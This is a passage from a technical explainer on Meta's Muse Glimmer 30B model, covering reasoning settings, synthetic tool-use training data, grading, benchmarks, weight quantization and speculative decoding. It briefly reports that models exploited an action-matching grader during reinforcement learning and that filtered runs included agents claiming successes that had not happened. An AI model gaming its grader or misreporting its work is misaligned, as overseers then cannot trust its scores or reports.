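Raising the reasoning strength from low to medium about doubles the number of tokens the model uses and adds 2.4 points, while going from medium to high doubles the tokens again for only 0.8 points more. At 24 tokens per second, roughly what Meta measured on an M4 Max Mac without the draft model, an average answer takes 23 seconds at low strength and almost two and a half minutes at xhigh. For this kind of question, medium looks like the best compromise on a home computer.

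### Why coding agents gain so little

When reasoning strength is raised from low to high, the model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, which involves fixing problems in existing software projects, rises by only 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500. Its LiveCodeBench Pro score rises by almost 28 points. Both tests involve programming, so the subject alone cannot explain the difference.

The way the model works on each test may explain more. In LiveCodeBench Pro, it has to write a complete program without running it, so it must find any errors by reasoning. In SWE-Bench, it has a command line and a file editor, so it can run the code, read the error message and try again, which can replace a long chain of thought. Some of the difficulty in SWE-Bench is also in finding the right file or working out what the project's developers wanted, and reasoning cannot supply information the model has not yet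 read.

However, access to tools can't be the whole explanation. On OSWorld, the desktop test, the model also sees the result of each action, yet its score rises by 11 points from low to xhigh. A screenshot may help less than an error message because it doesn't explain what went wrong. The flat scores on SWE-Bench Verified probably aren't due to a ceiling on that test either, since scores on SWE-Bench Pro are just as flat at around 51 percent.

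Another possibility is that the setting barely changes how much the model reasons in coding sessions. At low strength, it might think less before each step but take more steps, or it might follow the same routine from its training at every strength. Token and step counts for these tests would show which explanation is right, but Meta has not published them.

Meta recommends high or xhigh reasoning strength for coding and agent tasks. Its results support this for programming puzzles and desktop control, but show little benefit from either setting for routine software repair. Low strength scores about one point lower on repair tasks and may shorten the session.

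## Training the model to use tools

To learn tool use, a model needs practice with full mailboxes and busy calendars. Real ones are private and hard to collect in large numbers, so Meta generated artificial ones. It invented people, filled simulated apps with their messages and appointments, and recorded an agent carrying out tasks for them. Muse Glimmer trained on such recordings in the second phase of mid-training and again in supervised fine-tuning. Muse Spark was the agent in the recordings about privacy and safety, and probably in the others too.

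### Simulated people and their apps

The design follows Agents Research Environments, a platform for simulated worlds that Meta published in September 2025. *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced the platform, defines an app as a set of tools that share a store of data. Read tools only look up data, while write tools change it. An email app might have a read tool that searches messages and a write tool that sends them, both working on the same mailbox. A set of apps filled with one person's data is called a "universe".

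The clock in a universe keeps running while the agent works, and new events can change the situation. In one example from the paper, a user wants the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother and pass it to their father. The agent asks her in a chat app, but she replies by email. To finish the task, the agent has to react to the email instead of continuing to search the chat.

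Meta's researchers used an older Meta model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write the contents of the original universes. It wrote the contacts first, because emails and calendar entries refer to them. Each universe averaged about 400,000 tokens of raw text, three times Muse Glimmer's standard context window, so an agent with a window that size would have to search for what it needs. Some inconsistencies remained. The software did not check whether message times matched the calendar, or whether a photo mentioned in a chat existed among the files. Meta has not said whether its newer pipeline for Muse Glimmer checks these things.

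That pipeline simulates email, calendars, documents, WhatsApp and code repositories, and gives the agent ordinary command-line tools and access to the real web. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the simulated tools take the same arguments and return data in the same format as the real ones, which should help the model's skills carry over to real software. When the agent messages someone, a language model replies in that person's character. Tasks can span several simulated days.

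### One persona from profile to graded task

To create a persona, Meta's software first drew a few random attributes: a region, an age (usually between 25 and 35 and never under 18), and scores from 1 to 10 for five personality traits. A language model then turned these into a description of a person. To take an invented example, it might turn age 31, Europe, high conscientiousness and low extroversion into Marta, who manages productions at a small theatre in Porto, answers her email early in the morning and avoids phone calls. For some other personas, Meta added variety by giving the model a random passage of text and asking who might have written it.

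The pipeline then gives Marta 10 to 14 contacts, including Priya, the theatre's accountant. It picks the apps Marta would plausibly use and fills them with several weeks of emails, messages and appointments. Her calendar, for example, shows a rehearsal on Tuesday from two to three. The pipeline also writes her documents and the notes that her agent keeps as its memory.

Next, a language model reads a summary of Marta's universe and proposes goals for the agent, using only people and tools that exist there. One goal is to arrange a meeting. In a second step, the model rewrites this goal as a natural request: "Priya wants to discuss the budget. Find an hour next week and book it." If the mailbox lacks information the agent needs, this step also adds it, for example as an email from Priya saying she is free on Tuesday after two.

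Finally, the model writes a rubric, which is a list of checks for grading the result. Marta's might have four:

- The calendar contains a new one-hour event on Tuesday, starting at three or later.
- The invitation goes to Priya's email address.
- All other appointments are unchanged.
- The agent tells Marta when the meeting is.

The agent then attempts the task, and the pipeline grades the attempt. In Meta's published sample record, which covers a simpler task about the weather, the attempt passed both checks and earned a reward of 1.0.

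Grading is a likely source of errors in the data. *ARE* compares two graders on 450 hand-labelled runs. The first, a language model that received all the agent's actions and all the criteria at once, agreed with the human labels only 72 percent of the time, and almost half of the runs it accepted were failures. The second compared each write action with a list of correct ones. It required an exact match for details such as an email's ID, and used a language model only for flexible text such as the body of a message. It agreed with the human labels 98 percent of the time.

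Even so, models found ways to exploit it during reinforcement learning, and the researchers had to add another check. They also had the advantage of correct actions written by people who cross-checked each other's solutions. For Muse Glimmer's practice tasks, a model wrote the rubrics. Meta has not published the rubrics' accuracy or the number of personas and tasks.

### The message format

Muse Glimmer produces private reasoning, tool calls and answers to the user. Every message begins with a header that names its recipient, so the harness can tell them apart. A message to the model itself contains reasoning. A message to a tool makes the harness run that tool. A message to the user contains the final answer and ends the model's turn.

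The system prompt lists the valid recipients, with a separate entry for each function, such as viewing a file or creating one. It also describes each tool's name, purpose and arguments in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

The model writes its tool calls in XML, which puts labelled tags around each piece of text. One pair of tags encloses all the calls in a message, a second names the function, and another encloses each argument. Plain text and numbers go between the tags unchanged, while lists and nested data use JSON. Leaving text unchanged probably prevents some errors when an argument is program code, because in JSON the model would have to put a backslash before every quotation mark in the code, and one omission could make the whole call unreadable.

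The next table shows how Marta's request might proceed after the agent has read Priya's email and checked the calendar.

| Step | Sender and recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model to itself | Three o'clock on Tuesday suits both people |
| 2 | Model to calendar tool | Create an event on Tuesday from three to four, with "Priya" as the attendee |
| 3 | Calendar tool to model | Error: the attendee must be an email address |
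| 4 | Model to itself | The name caused the error, so the next step is to find her address |
| 5 | Model to contacts tool | Search for "Priya" |
| 6 | Contacts tool to model | Priya's email address |
| 7 | Model to calendar tool | Create the same event, with the email address as the attendee |
| 8 | Calendar tool to model | Event created |
| 9 | Model to user | The meeting with Priya is on Tuesday at three |

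Harnesses present tool results in different styles, so Meta trained the model on a range of them, including XML, code blocks, arrows, brackets and the prefix "Observation:". A model that had seen only one style might misread results in an unfamiliar harness.

### Which recordings Meta kept

Meta filtered the recordings before training on them. Fixed rules removed runs in which the agent failed to complete its goals, along with duplicates, incoherent text and runs that broke the illusion of a real setting. An automated judge then checked for unsupported claims and removed runs in which the agent invented facts or reported a success that had not happened. If, straight after the error in step 3, the agent had told Marta that the meeting was booked, the judge should have removed the run.

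A successful run can still contain mistakes, such as the call in step 2. Meta kept such runs but switched off training on the parts it judged undesirable, including bad tool calls and poor searches of the agent's memory. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss weights that already exclude the user's messages can do this:

loss = −Σₙ *w*ₙ ln *p*ₙ

Here *p*ₙ is the probability the model gives to token *n* of the recording, and *w*ₙ is that token's weight. In Marta's run, the tokens of step 2 would get a weight of 0.

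It would be simpler to train on the whole run or discard it, but training on all of it would teach the model to pass a name where the calendar needs an address, and only then to correct itself. Discarding it would lose a useful example of recovery. If Meta left the masked call in the recording, which its data format allows, the model still reads that call and the error message as context, and it trains on steps 4, 5 and 7, where the agent works out the problem and fixes it.

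With masking, the model should therefore learn how to respond to errors without learning to cause them. The runs Meta kept also include some of the corrections that a teacher's examples usually lack, but only for mistakes the recorded agent made. If that agent was Muse Spark, the smaller model will make other mistakes, and it has to learn to handle those through on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning.

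The filters may also teach the model to keep trying for too long. If a calendar service is down all day, the agent should eventually stop and tell Marta. That run fails its goal, so Meta's rules would remove it unless the rubric accepted an honest report of failure. The remaining training data would contain many errors that were fixed by trying again and few that could not be fixed that way. Meta has not published how often the recordings contain errors or how many end with a justified decision to stop.

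### Does the model recover from failed calls?

Meta lists failure recovery among Muse Glimmer's main capabilities. According to the model card, when a tool call fails or returns something unexpected, the model "diagnoses the error and retries rather than halt". The training methods make this claim plausible, but none of Meta's published tests measures it directly.

The closest existing test is part of the GAIA2 benchmark, which Meta's researchers built on Agents Research Environments. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 800 core tasks and 320 variants of them. Half of the variants form a set called Noise, in which tools fail at random, their arguments change, and irrelevant events such as spam emails arrive while the agent works. The default failure probability is 10 percent. If each call fails independently at that rate, an agent making 20 calls has an 88 percent chance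 of at least one failure.

Scores in *ARE* suggest that the Noise tasks are harder than the core ones. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, averaged about 48 percent on the five core categories but scored 35 percent on Noise. For Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 38 and 28 percent. The comparison is rough because the Noise tasks are based on only a fifth of the core tasks. These are also 2025 models, so their scores are a poor guide to how a newer model would do.

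Meta ran Muse Glimmer only on GAIA2's 800 core tasks, leaving out Noise. One core category, adaptability, tests reactions to unexpected events, such as a friend who replies with a different time for a meeting. This is relevant to the "unexpected result" part of Meta's claim, but Meta's main GAIA2 score combines all five categories. The benchmark also resembles Muse Glimmer's practice data. Both use the same kind of simulated universe and include execution, search, adaptability and time as categories. Meta screened its benchmarks for contamination, which should catch copied tasks, but the format would still be familiar to the model.

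The usual GAIA2 grader can penalise some kinds of recovery from mistakes. It compares the agent's write actions with the correct ones, so an agent that creates an event at the wrong place and then corrects it fails, even if the final calendar is right. The researchers chose this deliberately because an action can do harm before the agent reverses it. For Muse Glimmer, Meta used a language model as the judge, which compared both the actions and the final state with the reference solution. It is unclear how that judge treated corrected mistakes.

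Coding tests offer indirect evidence about how well Muse Glimmer recovers from errors. It solves about three quarters of the SWE-Bench Verified tasks, where it can test its code and try again. Some of those solutions probably involved recovery, but the score does not separate them from tasks the model got right the first time. Hugging Face also demonstrated Muse Glimmer setting up a copy of itself on a cloud server. The instructions told the model to inspect the logs if the server failed to start, so any recovery there would have been partly prompted.

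A direct test would run the same tasks with and without injected errors and compare how many the model completes. It should include errors that a retry cannot fix, to see whether the model stops, and it should check for duplicate actions. For example, an email server might send a message but lose the connection before confirming it, and an agent that simply retries would send the email twice.

### TauBench and PinchBench

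Meta reports two more tool-use tests but gives no scores for Gemma4-31B or Qwen3.6-27B on either. In TauBench, the model works as a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, talking to a simulated customer and using the company's tools. The grader checks the final state of the company's database, the agent's actions and what it told the customer. PinchBench has 24 office tasks, such as writing a market report, analysing data or sorting email. Meta ran both tests itself and averaged the results over four runs.

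| Test | Tasks | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TauBench, airline | 50 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| TauBench, retail | 110 | 86.0 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| TauBench, telecoms | 114 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 94.1 | 92.1 |
| PinchBench | 24 | 89.0 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 90.7 |

The scores are high, and reasoning strength barely affects them. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so each is worth two points, and the range from 77 to 79 is a difference of one task. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks alone could shift the score by more than ten points in either direction.

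An average also doesn't show how consistent the model is. A score of 78 could mean that the model always solves the same 78 percent of the tasks, or that it has a 78 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt. In the second case, it would solve a task four times in a row only 37 percent of the time. Consistency matters to someone who gives an agent the same job every day, but Meta reports only the averages.

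These results are hard to judge without scores from rival models. Google reported 69.3 for Gemma4-31B on a telecoms version of the test, compared with Muse Glimmer's 94.1, but the two companies may have used different simulated customers and settings.

PinchBench is even weaker evidence. It has so few tasks that each is worth about four points, and a language model judge assigns part of the score. Meta calls the benchmark "primarily diagnostic" for these two reasons. The judge checks whether a report agrees with the evidence the agent gathered, so a report that faithfully repeats a mistaken web page could still score well.

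### Where the format breaks in practice

All these scores depend on software that parses the model's messages correctly. Most harnesses expect tool calls in the JSON format of OpenAI's interface, so the program running the model has to translate Muse Glimmer's headers and XML into that format. Several known problems occur during this translation.

Meta warns developers not to stop the model at the token that marks the end of a message. The model's turn can continue after that token, and a client that stops there "collapses parallel tool calling". Suppose the agent needs to search Marta's email and her calendar at the same time. Each message has one recipient, so the two calls presumably need two messages, and the client would cut the model off after the first. The calendar search would then never run, with no error to show it. The correct stopping points are the end-of-turn and end-of-text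 tokens.

Outdated software causes more visible faults. The llama.cpp project added support for Muse Glimmer on the day of its release, and versions before build b10353 can't load the model. Some early builds can load it but can't interpret its messages. Answers then begin with the raw header of a message from the model to itself, so a harness might show the user private reasoning and miss the tool call that follows. Updating llama.cpp fixes both problems.

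Users also have to start llama.cpp with the option `--jinja`, which activates the model's chat template. AtomicChat's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), a page for an independently compressed set of files, says that tool-call parsing does not work without it. The page adds that at the default reasoning strength, the model can use its whole token budget on reasoning, even when the answer is short. The sample OpenClaw settings from Hugging Face limit each reply to 8,192 tokens. If the model reaches that limit while reasoning, the reply ends before the tool call is written. Raising the limit or choosing a lower reasoning strength should help.

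These warnings come from publishers of the model files. Independent reports of tool-calling faults in Muse Glimmer are hard to find, which could mean that the faults are rare or that users blame their harness instead. Gemma 4 has had similar trouble, which one participant in *Gemma 4 bug fixes and Research Request*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, attributes mainly to mismatches between the model's own format and the software around it, such as outdated templates inside converted files and faulty parsers in the programs that run the model. Muse Glimmer also has its own non-JSON format and relies on many of the same programs, so when a tool call fails on a home computer, the cause may be the software rather than the model.

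## Compressing the weights to fit 24 or 32 GB

The weights of Muse Glimmer's language model take up 55.7 GB in BF16, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B*. This figure excludes the image encoder and matches the 27.85 billion parameters implied by the layer dimensions, at two bytes each. A top consumer graphics card has 32 GB of memory, so Meta aimed to get the language model below 20 GB to leave room for the KV cache, the image encoder and the draft model.

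Meta compressed the weights with quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. It did this after training had finished. For Gemma 4, Google instead used quantization-aware training, in which the model is trained with rounded weights so that it can adapt to them.

### How quantization works

Four bits can represent only 16 values, far too few for all the weights in a matrix. The software therefore splits the matrix into small groups of weights and stores a scale for each group. It divides each weight by its group's scale, rounds the result to an integer and stores it. When the model runs, the software multiplies the integer by the scale to get an approximation of the original weight.

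The table shows an invented group of six weights. The largest in magnitude is −0.35, and the 4-bit integers run from −7 to 7, so the scale is 0.35 / 7 = 0.05. In the last two columns, the second weight is −1.40 instead of −0.35.

| Original weight | 4-bit integer | Restored weight | Restored next to −1.40, 4 bits | Restored next to −1.40, 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
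| −0.35 | −7 | −0.35 | – | – |
| 0.07 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.28 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| −0.21 | −4 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

One unusually large weight raises the scale to 0.20, so neighbouring weights of 0.12 and 0.28 both round to 0.20. Six bits allow integers from −31 to 31, which makes the steps more than four times finer.

Smaller groups limit the damage from such outliers, but every group needs its own scale. A 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight in a group of 32, and an eighth of a bit in a group of 128. Q4_K, the 4-bit format in llama.cpp that Meta used, also stores an offset for each group of 32. It packs the scales and offsets tightly and uses 4.5 bits per weight in total.

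### The 16.8 GB version

Rounding some matrices does more harm than rounding others. Meta started from Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp scheme that stores most matrices in 4 bits. The scheme uses higher precision for the output projection and, in some layers, for the value matrix and the last matrix of the feed-forward block.

Muse Glimmer's design suggests why the value matrices and the last feed-forward matrix in each layer could be sensitive. Sixteen query heads share each value vector, so an error there affects all of them, and the output of the last feed-forward matrix goes directly into the vector that later layers use. Going from 4 to 6 bits in all 52 layers would add about 22 MB for the value matrices but 1.7 GB for the feed-forward ones, which is a good reason to use the higher precision in only some layers.

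Meta made two changes to the scheme. It stored the output projection in 5 bits instead of 6, and used groups of 128 weights for the output projection and the 6-bit matrices, where the standard formats use groups of 32 and 16. Larger groups need fewer scales and avoid a problem with groups of 16 in MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. Meta reports negligible loss of quality from either change. The resulting file is 16.8 GB, compared with 17.31 GB for a standard Q4_K_M file from bartowski, an independent publisher of compressed models.

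Meta compared this version with several other methods. As GPTQ rounds weights, it adjusts the remaining ones to offset the rounding errors. AWQ rescales the weights so that the ones multiplying large inputs lose less precision. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, with a scale for every 16 weights. Meta first measured how much each method worsened the model's predictions on text and code held back for testing. Q4_K_M, with Meta's changes, gave the smallest file, so Meta chose it for devices with 24 GB.

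### The search behind the 19.7 GB version

For devices with 32 GB, Meta let software choose the precision of each matrix separately. The model has 418 of these matrices: eight in each of the 52 layers, plus the token embedding and the output projection. Each could be stored at 4, 5 or 6 bits per weight, which gives 3⁴¹⁸ combinations, or about 10¹⁹⁹, if the memory limit is ignored.

#### The greedy method

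Meta's own method, Greedy-KL, starts with every unit at 6 bits. It then lowers precision wherever doing so adds the least KL divergence from the BF16 model per byte saved. Suppose compressing one matrix saves 30 MB and adds 0.0003 to the divergence, while compressing another saves 1 MB and adds 0.0001. The method compresses the first matrix first because that adds a tenth as much divergence per megabyte saved. It uses any leftover space to raise the most sensitive 4-bit units to 5 bits.

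This kind of method can go wrong when errors interact. Two matrices might each tolerate 4 bits on their own but not together. *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from Llama-3-8B. Removing one set of blocks raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.5 to 188, but removing further blocks as well lowered it to 24. A method that adds up the damage from each block would have predicted a further rise. Removing blocks is much harsher than rounding weights, though, and the researchers found that the total error differs from the sum of the individual errors especially at strong compression, such as below 3 bits per parameter. The problem should be milder at 4 to 6 bits.

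#### The evolutionary method

EvoPress tests whole models instead of adding up separate errors. In its original form, it works as follows:

1. The software compresses each unit separately at every available level and stores the results. It can then assemble any candidate model from stored pieces.
2. It picks a starting assignment that meets the memory limit.
3. It makes a number of copies, for example 64. In each copy, it lowers the precision of one random unit by a level and raises that of another unit of the same size, so the total size stays the same.
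4. It runs all the copies on a very short text and keeps the few with the lowest KL divergence from the uncompressed model. It tests these on more text and narrows them down again. The final round includes the parent model and uses 20 to 50 times as much text as the first.
5. The winner becomes the parent for the next round. If no copy beats the old parent, the old parent stays.

The short first round saves most of the computation by eliminating poor candidates early. Sieberling and colleagues tested their search on a problem with 8,008 possible answers, few enough to check them all, and it found the best one after 56 model evaluations. The search only takes small steps from a single candidate, so it could get stuck on a harder problem. The researchers argue that the approach suits compression because small changes in compression usually cause small changes in quality.

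Meta adapted the method to its 418 units. The winning assignment has 51 units at 4 bits, 130 at 5 bits and 237 at 6 bits, and the weights take up 19.65 GB. If all the units were the same size, this mix would average about 5.9 bits per weight, including the scales. The actual average is 5.6, so larger matrices must have fewer bits per weight on average than smaller ones. The token embedding, one of the two largest matrices, is stored at 4 bits.

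#### How close the files are to 4 bits

Meta describes both versions as having "approximately 4-bit precision". Dividing the file sizes by the number of weights gives 4.8 bits per weight for the smaller version and 5.6 for the larger. At exactly 4 bits per weight, with no scales, the file would be 13.9 GB. The description is loose for the smaller version and misleading for the larger, in which fewer than half the weights can be in 4-bit form. The larger file still has "Q4" in its name, so users who choose by name may expect a smaller download.

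### How much accuracy compression costs

Meta tested the main candidates on 15 benchmarks covering reasoning and agent tasks.

| Version | Weights | Average score | Average response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 55.7 GB | 75.7% | 11,070 |
| EvoPress | 19.65 GB | 75.6% | 11,417 |
| Greedy-KL | – | 75.3% | 10,754 |
| Adapted Q4_K_M | 16.8 GB | 74.8% | 10,774 |
| NVFP4 with 8-bit MXFP8 | – | 74.4% | 10,988 |

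The larger version loses 0.1 points and the smaller one 0.9. Meta's model card gives the losses as 0.2 and 1.0 percent, slightly different from what the rounded averages imply. EvoPress beats the greedy method by only 0.3 points, which is consistent with errors interacting little at this level of compression.

Heavier compression can make a reasoning model produce longer reasoning, which would cancel some of the benefit on a slow computer. With Muse Glimmer's compressed weights, average response lengths stay within about 3 percent of those at BF16, with no consistent increase or decrease. Meta attributes this to its cautious choice of precision.

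#### What the average can hide

*Muse Glimmer 30B* doesn't name the 15 benchmarks or give their separate scores. An average loss of 0.9 points could mean a small drop on every test, or a drop of 13.5 points on one test and none on the other 14. Meta claims in its model card that compression causes "minimum to no degradation on agentic tasks", but there is no separate average for agentic tasks to check this against. The report gives no margins of error, so the differences of 0.1 and 0.3 points could be due to chance.

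Even on a single test, a compressed model can score about the same as the original while getting different questions right. On a 1,000-question test, if it misses 39 questions that the original got right and gets 30 right that the original missed, its score falls by only 0.9 points although 69 results have changed. Researchers call these changes flips. Unsloth notes that KL divergence correlates closely with flips, so it uses KL divergence to judge its own compression. Meta used KL divergence in its search but has not published the final values or a count of flips.

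The compressed image encoder takes up 1.4 GB, or about 6 bits per parameter. Meta also reports no test that isolates how this compression affects the reading of screenshots. Its first comparison covered text and code but did not break down the results by language. The model card, which Unsloth reproduces alongside its own files, warns of "minor quality differences in edge cases".

#### Outside measurements

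Few outsiders have measured the loss. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, converted Meta's smaller version for Macs and tested it on 200 grade-school mathematics problems. It scored 97.0 percent, the same as Meta's original file in llama.cpp. This suggests the conversion works, but both files contain the same rounded weights, and the developers did not run the BF16 version for comparison. The problems are also easy for a model of this size. On a small privacy test, the two programs' results differed by more than 8 percentage points, which the developers attributed to noise. Tests this small can miss a loss of one percentage point.

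Unsloth's own versions range from 2 to 8 bits. Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs*, a page on its latest compression method, reports lower KL divergence than Unsloth's earlier method at the same file size. But Unsloth's Muse Glimmer guide gives no quality scores for these versions, and its benchmark table repeats Meta's results. Unsloth also advertises a demonstration in which a 2-bit version makes more than 100 tool calls, but this doesn't show how often the version makes mistakes. For now, Meta's 15-benchmark average is the best available evidence of quality, and it applies only to Meta's own files.

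### Adding up the memory

An agent needs memory for more than the language model. The table adds up the file sizes from Meta's model card and the KV cache for one request at the full standard length of 131,072 tokens.

| Part | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 16.8 GB | 19.7 GB |
| Image encoder | 1.4 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Draft model | 1.6 GB | 1.6 GB |
| KV cache | 1.8 GB | 1.8 GB |
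| **Total** | **21.6 GB** | **24.5 GB** |

Meta estimates about 20 GB and 23 GB for the weights plus a "working context". The weights alone take 19.8 and 22.7 GB, so those estimates leave almost no memory for the context of a long session.

A graphics card sold as 24 GB normally has 24 GiB, which is 25.8 GB in the decimal units used here. On such a card, the smaller version with all its parts leaves about 4 GB for temporary results and the computer's display. The larger version would leave just over 1 GB, which is too little to rely on. However, someone who needs neither images nor the draft model could run the larger version, which gives slightly better answers, in about 21.5 GB.

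With the cache for four simultaneous full-length requests, the smaller version needs 27 GB and no longer fits on a 24 GB card. The larger version needs 30 GB, which should still fit on a 32 GB card.

On a PC with a smaller graphics card, llama.cpp can keep part of the model in main memory or on disk, though Unsloth warns that this slows generation. The alternative is to compress the weights further. Unsloth recommends 12 to 14 GB of memory for its 2-bit version and 14 to 15 GB for its 3-bit version, but the loss of quality at those sizes is unknown.

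### Why a Mac needs more

In a PC, the graphics card has its own memory, and the operating system and other programs mostly use the main memory. A recent Mac has one pool, called unified memory, which the processor and graphics share. A Mac with 64 or 128 GB can therefore give a model far more memory than a consumer graphics card has, but on a smaller Mac the model has to share limited memory with macOS, the browser and the agent's harness.

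macOS also limits how much of the pool the graphics processor can use. The limit depends on the machine and the version of macOS, but a common rule of thumb for smaller Macs is two-thirds to three-quarters of the total. That would give the model about 17 to 19 GB on a 24 GB Mac. The smaller version needs 18.6 GB for text alone with a full-length cache, so it would barely fit, if at all, and the image encoder and draft model would not. A 32 GB Mac would allow about 23 to 26 GB, enough for the smaller version with everything included. Users can raise the limit, but this leaves less for other programs.

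Other developers' recommendations fit these estimates. Unsloth suggests a 32 GB Mac for its 4-bit version and a 48 GB Mac for its 6-bit version, though the 6-bit version also runs on a 32 GB RTX 5090 graphics card. SGLang recommends at least 48 GB on a Mac, even for the conversion of Meta's smaller version. Meta's 24 GB target is therefore realistic for a graphics card, but 32 GB is a safer choice for a Mac.

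### Fine-tuning takes much more memory

Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight to train the model further, for example on a company's own tools, needs far more memory than running the model. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the running averages that guide training. That comes to about 450 GB for the language model, not counting intermediate results. Hugging Face gives a practical minimum of eight data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each.

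LoRA is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each chosen matrix. The add-on consists of two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the original. With a width of 16, a typical starting value, the add-on for a feed-forward matrix of 6,656 × 19,968 has

16 × (6,656 + 19,968) = 425,984 parameters

which is about 0.3 percent of the matrix's 132.9 million. The saving is in training, because the frozen weights still have to be in memory. In BF16 they take up 55.7 GB, so Hugging Face puts the minimum for LoRA at one 80 GB GPU, processing one example at a time.

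QLoRA reduces memory use further by compressing the frozen weights as well. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer Fine-tuning Guide* reports a peak of 22.57 GiB with this method, which just fits on a 24 GB card. Unsloth reached this figure by moving the token embedding to the computer's main memory and training on one example of at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Hugging Face's 80 GB minimum therefore applies to BF16 training but not to all fine-tuning.

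The 1,024-token limit on training examples is a serious restriction for an agent model. A single full-HD screenshot exceeds it, and a recorded session with several emails and tool calls can be even longer. Unsloth also ran reinforcement learning on two 16 GB cards with sequences of 1,536 tokens, but 3,072 tokens did not fit. A home computer that can run Muse Glimmer with a context of 131,072 tokens can therefore train it only on short exchanges.

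## Faster generation with a draft model

Compression also makes Muse Glimmer faster, because generation speed on a home computer depends mostly on how many bytes the processor reads for each token. The draft model speeds up generation further by letting the main model produce several tokens for each read of its weights.

### The limit set by memory bandwidth

A dense model's weights don't fit into the small, fast memory inside a graphics processor, so the processor has to fetch nearly all of them from the larger, slower memory again for every token. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can fetch per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

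tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

The RTX 5090's bandwidth is specified at 1,792 GB/s. Apple lists up to 546 GB/s for the M4 Max and either 460 or 614 GB/s for the M5 Max, depending on the number of graphics cores, according to AppleInsider's *MacBook Pro with M5 Pro and M5 Max arrive with few surprises*. The table uses the faster variant of each Apple chip, the 16.8 GB version of the model, and the speeds Meta measured without the draft model.

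| Machine | Bandwidth | Ceiling, tokens per second | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 107 | 74.9 | 70% |
| M4 Max | 546 GB/s | 33 | 23.7 | 73% |
| M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 37 | 26.6 | 73% |

The true ceilings are about 5 percent higher, because the model looks up a single row of the token embedding instead of reading the whole matrix. Three different machines reach almost the same share of their ceilings, which suggests that bandwidth is the main limit on all of them. Meta doesn't specify which variants of the Apple chips it used. With the slower variants, both Macs would have reached 97 percent of the ceiling, which is more than software usually achieves.

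Smaller files therefore run faster. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026), a post by the SGLang developers, who worked with Meta on the launch, reports tests on the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from NVIDIA. The uncompressed model ran at 4.4 tokens per second, and a version about a third of the size ran at 12.1. On an M5 Pro Mac, Meta's smaller file ran at 15.3 tokens per second. The larger one, which gives slightly better answers, ran at 12.6, about 18 percent slower. Other dense models have the same limit. *llamacpp benchmarks speculative decoding* reports about 17 tokens per second for models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on an older M3 Max.

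The processor also has to read the KV cache to generate each token. With a context of 131,072 tokens, Muse Glimmer's cache adds 1.8 GB to the 16.8 GB of weights and lowers the maximum generation speed by about 10 percent. Qwen3.6-27B's much larger cache would lower its maximum speed more.

### How speculative decoding works

While the processor waits for weights to arrive, most of its capacity for arithmetic is idle. Once it has fetched a weight, it can apply it to 16 tokens almost as quickly as to one. Ordinary generation can't take advantage of this, because the model needs each token before it can start on the next. Speculative decoding guesses the next few tokens first and then checks them all together:

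1. The draft model proposes a run of tokens.
2. The main model processes the whole run in one pass and calculates its own probabilities at each position.
3. The software goes through the proposals from left to right and keeps them up to the first one it rejects.
4. The main model supplies a replacement for the rejected token. If the software accepted everything, the main model adds one more token at the end.
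5. The next cycle starts from there.

Suppose the draft is "Tuesday at two for an hour", but the main model would have written "three" instead of "two". The software keeps "Tuesday at", adds "three" and discards the rest, because the draft model wrote it to follow "two". That pass produced three tokens instead of one. Even if the first drafted token is wrong, the pass still produces one token, so drafting can waste time but can't stop generation.

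#### Why the output stays the same

The rule for accepting a drafted token depends on how the software chooses tokens. In greedy decoding, the software always chooses the most probable token. *DynaDFlash* (2026) explains that it then accepts a drafted token only if the main model ranks that token first, so the final text is the same as without drafting.

In sampling, the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The usual rule accepts a proposed token *x* with probability

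min(1, *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

where *p* is the main model's probability and *q* the draft model's. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model underrated, in proportion to *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*). The next table works through an invented case.

| Next token | Main model | Draft model | Chance of acceptance | Share from accepted drafts | Share from replacements | Total |
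|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.50 | 0.70 | 71% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Thursday | 0.30 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Friday | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The totals always equal the main model's probabilities, because accepted drafts contribute the smaller of *p* and *q* for each token, and replacements make up the rest of *p*. A bad draft model therefore slows generation down without making the text worse.

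In practice, checking many tokens at once slightly alters the rounding, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Morishige (2026), in *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark*, ran nine questions with and without drafting and got the same results.

### How many tokens each pass produces

Let *a*ᵢ be the chance that the software accepts proposal *i* after accepting all the earlier ones. With *B* proposals, the average number of tokens per pass is

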